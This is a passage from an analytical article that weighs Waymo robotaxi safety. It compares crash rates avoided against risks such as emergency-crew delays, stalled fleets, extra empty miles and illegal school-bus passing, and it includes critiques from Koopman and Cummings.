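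The model estimates how much a quicker reaction helps when everything else is equal, including the speed beforehand, so it can't show whether an attentive person would have been driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars at a school just as children were arriving. By the same calculation, the model driver would have stopped in time from 10 mph, despite the slower reaction, and the robotaxi would have stopped in time from 15 mph, the limit on the stretch it had just left. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough near the school at that hour, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

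Many real drivers would have done worse than the model's fully attentive driver. Someone looking at a phone at 25 mph might have hit the girl without braking. The model is therefore a stricter standard of attention than average human driving, but it leaves out the judgement that makes some drivers slow down before they see a child. Waymo ran the model itself, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash. Waymo also can't turn the model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive.

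### A ledger of gains and losses

A driverless car is never drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Its crash rate reflects this and everything else it does better or worse than a human driver. A fleet that drives *N* miles a year avoids *N* × (*h* − *a*) serious crashes, where *h* and *a* are the human and automated rates of serious crashes per mile. At Waymo's published rates and 6 million miles a week, the fleet avoids about 63 crashes a year that would have caused a serious injury or death.

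The losses column should contain only harm that crash rates miss and dangers that have not yet hurt enough people to show up in those rates. If a robotaxi misreads a scene and hits somebody, that crash is already in *a*, and listing it as a loss would count it twice. The table shows how often some of the events in the losses column would have to happen to cancel the 63 avoided crashes. The chances of harm are invented for illustration.

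| Event | Assumed chance of a death or serious injury | Events a year needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi delays an ambulance or fire engine | 1 in 50 | 3,150 |
| Drivers swerve around a stalled robotaxi | 1 in 1,000 | 63,000 |
| Robotaxi enters a lane where people are working | 1 in 1,000 | 63,000 |
| Robotaxi passes a school bus that is loading children | 1 in 10,000 | 630,000 |

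Waymo reported 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days in the autumn of 2026, a rate of about 100 a year. Even if the true number were ten times as high and each incident were ten times as dangerous as assumed, they would offset only about a sixth of the safety gain.

Delays to emergency crews are a more serious concern. San Francisco, which has about a third of Waymo's fleet, records dozens of robotaxi incidents a month. At 50 a month there and a similar rate per car elsewhere, the national total would be about 1,800 a year. If every incident delayed an emergency crew, the expected harm would be 36 deaths or serious injuries, enough to offset more than half of the gain. If one in ten did, it would be about four. The result depends on the share of incidents that delay a crew, which nobody has published, and on how often a delay changes a patient's outcome.

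#### One bad night

Correlated failure, in which many cars fail at once, could offset the safety gain more abruptly, especially for deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, people driving Waymo's current yearly mileage would be involved in about seven fatal crashes. If driverless cars reduce fatal crashes by the same proportion as injuries, the fleet prevents about six of those a year. A stalled fleet that blocked an evacuation route and caused six deaths would cancel a year's gain, and a disaster that caused 60 extra deaths once in ten years would cancel a decade's gain.

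No such disaster has happened, but a clean record over a few years can't rule out an event that might occur once in ten.

#### Extra miles

Crash rates per mile also don't account for how far the cars drive to carry each passenger. Waymo's cars in California cover nearly half their miles empty, so a mile somebody used to drive in their own car may become almost two robotaxi miles. An 82 percent reduction in injury crashes per mile would then be about 64 percent per passenger trip. Waymo says its service would have to increase total traffic by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes. This understates its case, because at its published rates crashes would rise only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each mile that people no longer drive.

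#### Entries that nobody measures

The safety gain depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi ride prevents more harm than average if it replaces a trip by a drunk driver, and less if it replaces a trip by bus or with a sober taxi driver. Nobody publishes how many rides are of each kind.

Waymo's crash comparison also leaves out crashes in which no vehicle touched the robotaxi, because police data likewise omit uninvolved human-driven cars. If a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash may not count against Waymo. No one records the cases in which a robotaxi's steady driving keeps the cars behind it at a safer speed, or the dangerous situations that human drivers used to resolve.

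### The cost of waiting

Supporters of rapid expansion argue that delay leads to more deaths. In RAND's model, deploying automated cars when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. By its published rates, Waymo's cars are already well past "slightly safer". In its update at 170 million miles, Waymo calculated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At 6 million miles a week, they would prevent about one every six days. If automated cars did 1 percent of American driving and had half the human death rate, each year of delay would mean nearly 200 more deaths.

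Philip Koopman objects that past miles may not predict future safety, because Waymo keeps changing its software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he says the school bus violations either went unnoticed for years or appeared with a new software version. In the first case, he asks what else Waymo has missed. In the second, millions of safe miles on older software did not predict the new version's dangerous behaviour. Waymo's account of a faulty update in August 2025 fits the second possibility.

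Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars passed school buses illegally perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and doesn't show the calculation alongside it, so it is weaker evidence than the crash studies. But it illustrates how a fleet could be much safer on average while being more dangerous in one situation. He also notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras, and that only 2 percent of the human drivers caught there reoffend. Waymo's cars kept passing buses illegally after the company said it had fixed them.

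In a reply to his article, a reader asked whether a few rare weaknesses would be worth accepting in exchange for many fewer deaths and injuries, and pointed out that ordinary drivers break traffic rules every day. Waymo's average injury crash rate supports that view, since it has stayed about 80 percent below the human rate through many versions of the software. That average would hardly have changed, however, if a child had died beside a school bus.

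Missy Cummings' complaint about undisclosed remote help gives another reason to doubt average crash rates. The published rates describe cars that can usually get an answer from a person within seconds, and they may not hold when those people are overloaded.

Averages also don't show who is at risk. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 87 fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 56 fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had, so the benefits extend beyond passengers. But road workers, children boarding a bus and patients waiting for an ambulance bear most of the newer risks, and they have no say in whether a company keeps its cars running while it tests a repair.

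The two positions conflict less when a pause is narrow. Austin accounts for about 8 percent of Waymo's mileage. If Waymo had stopped driving there for four hours on each of 180 school days a year, it would have lost about 0.6 percent of its miles, assuming its cars drive evenly through the day. At its current fleet size, that would mean one additional serious crash every two and a half years, compared with about 63 a year if the whole service stopped.
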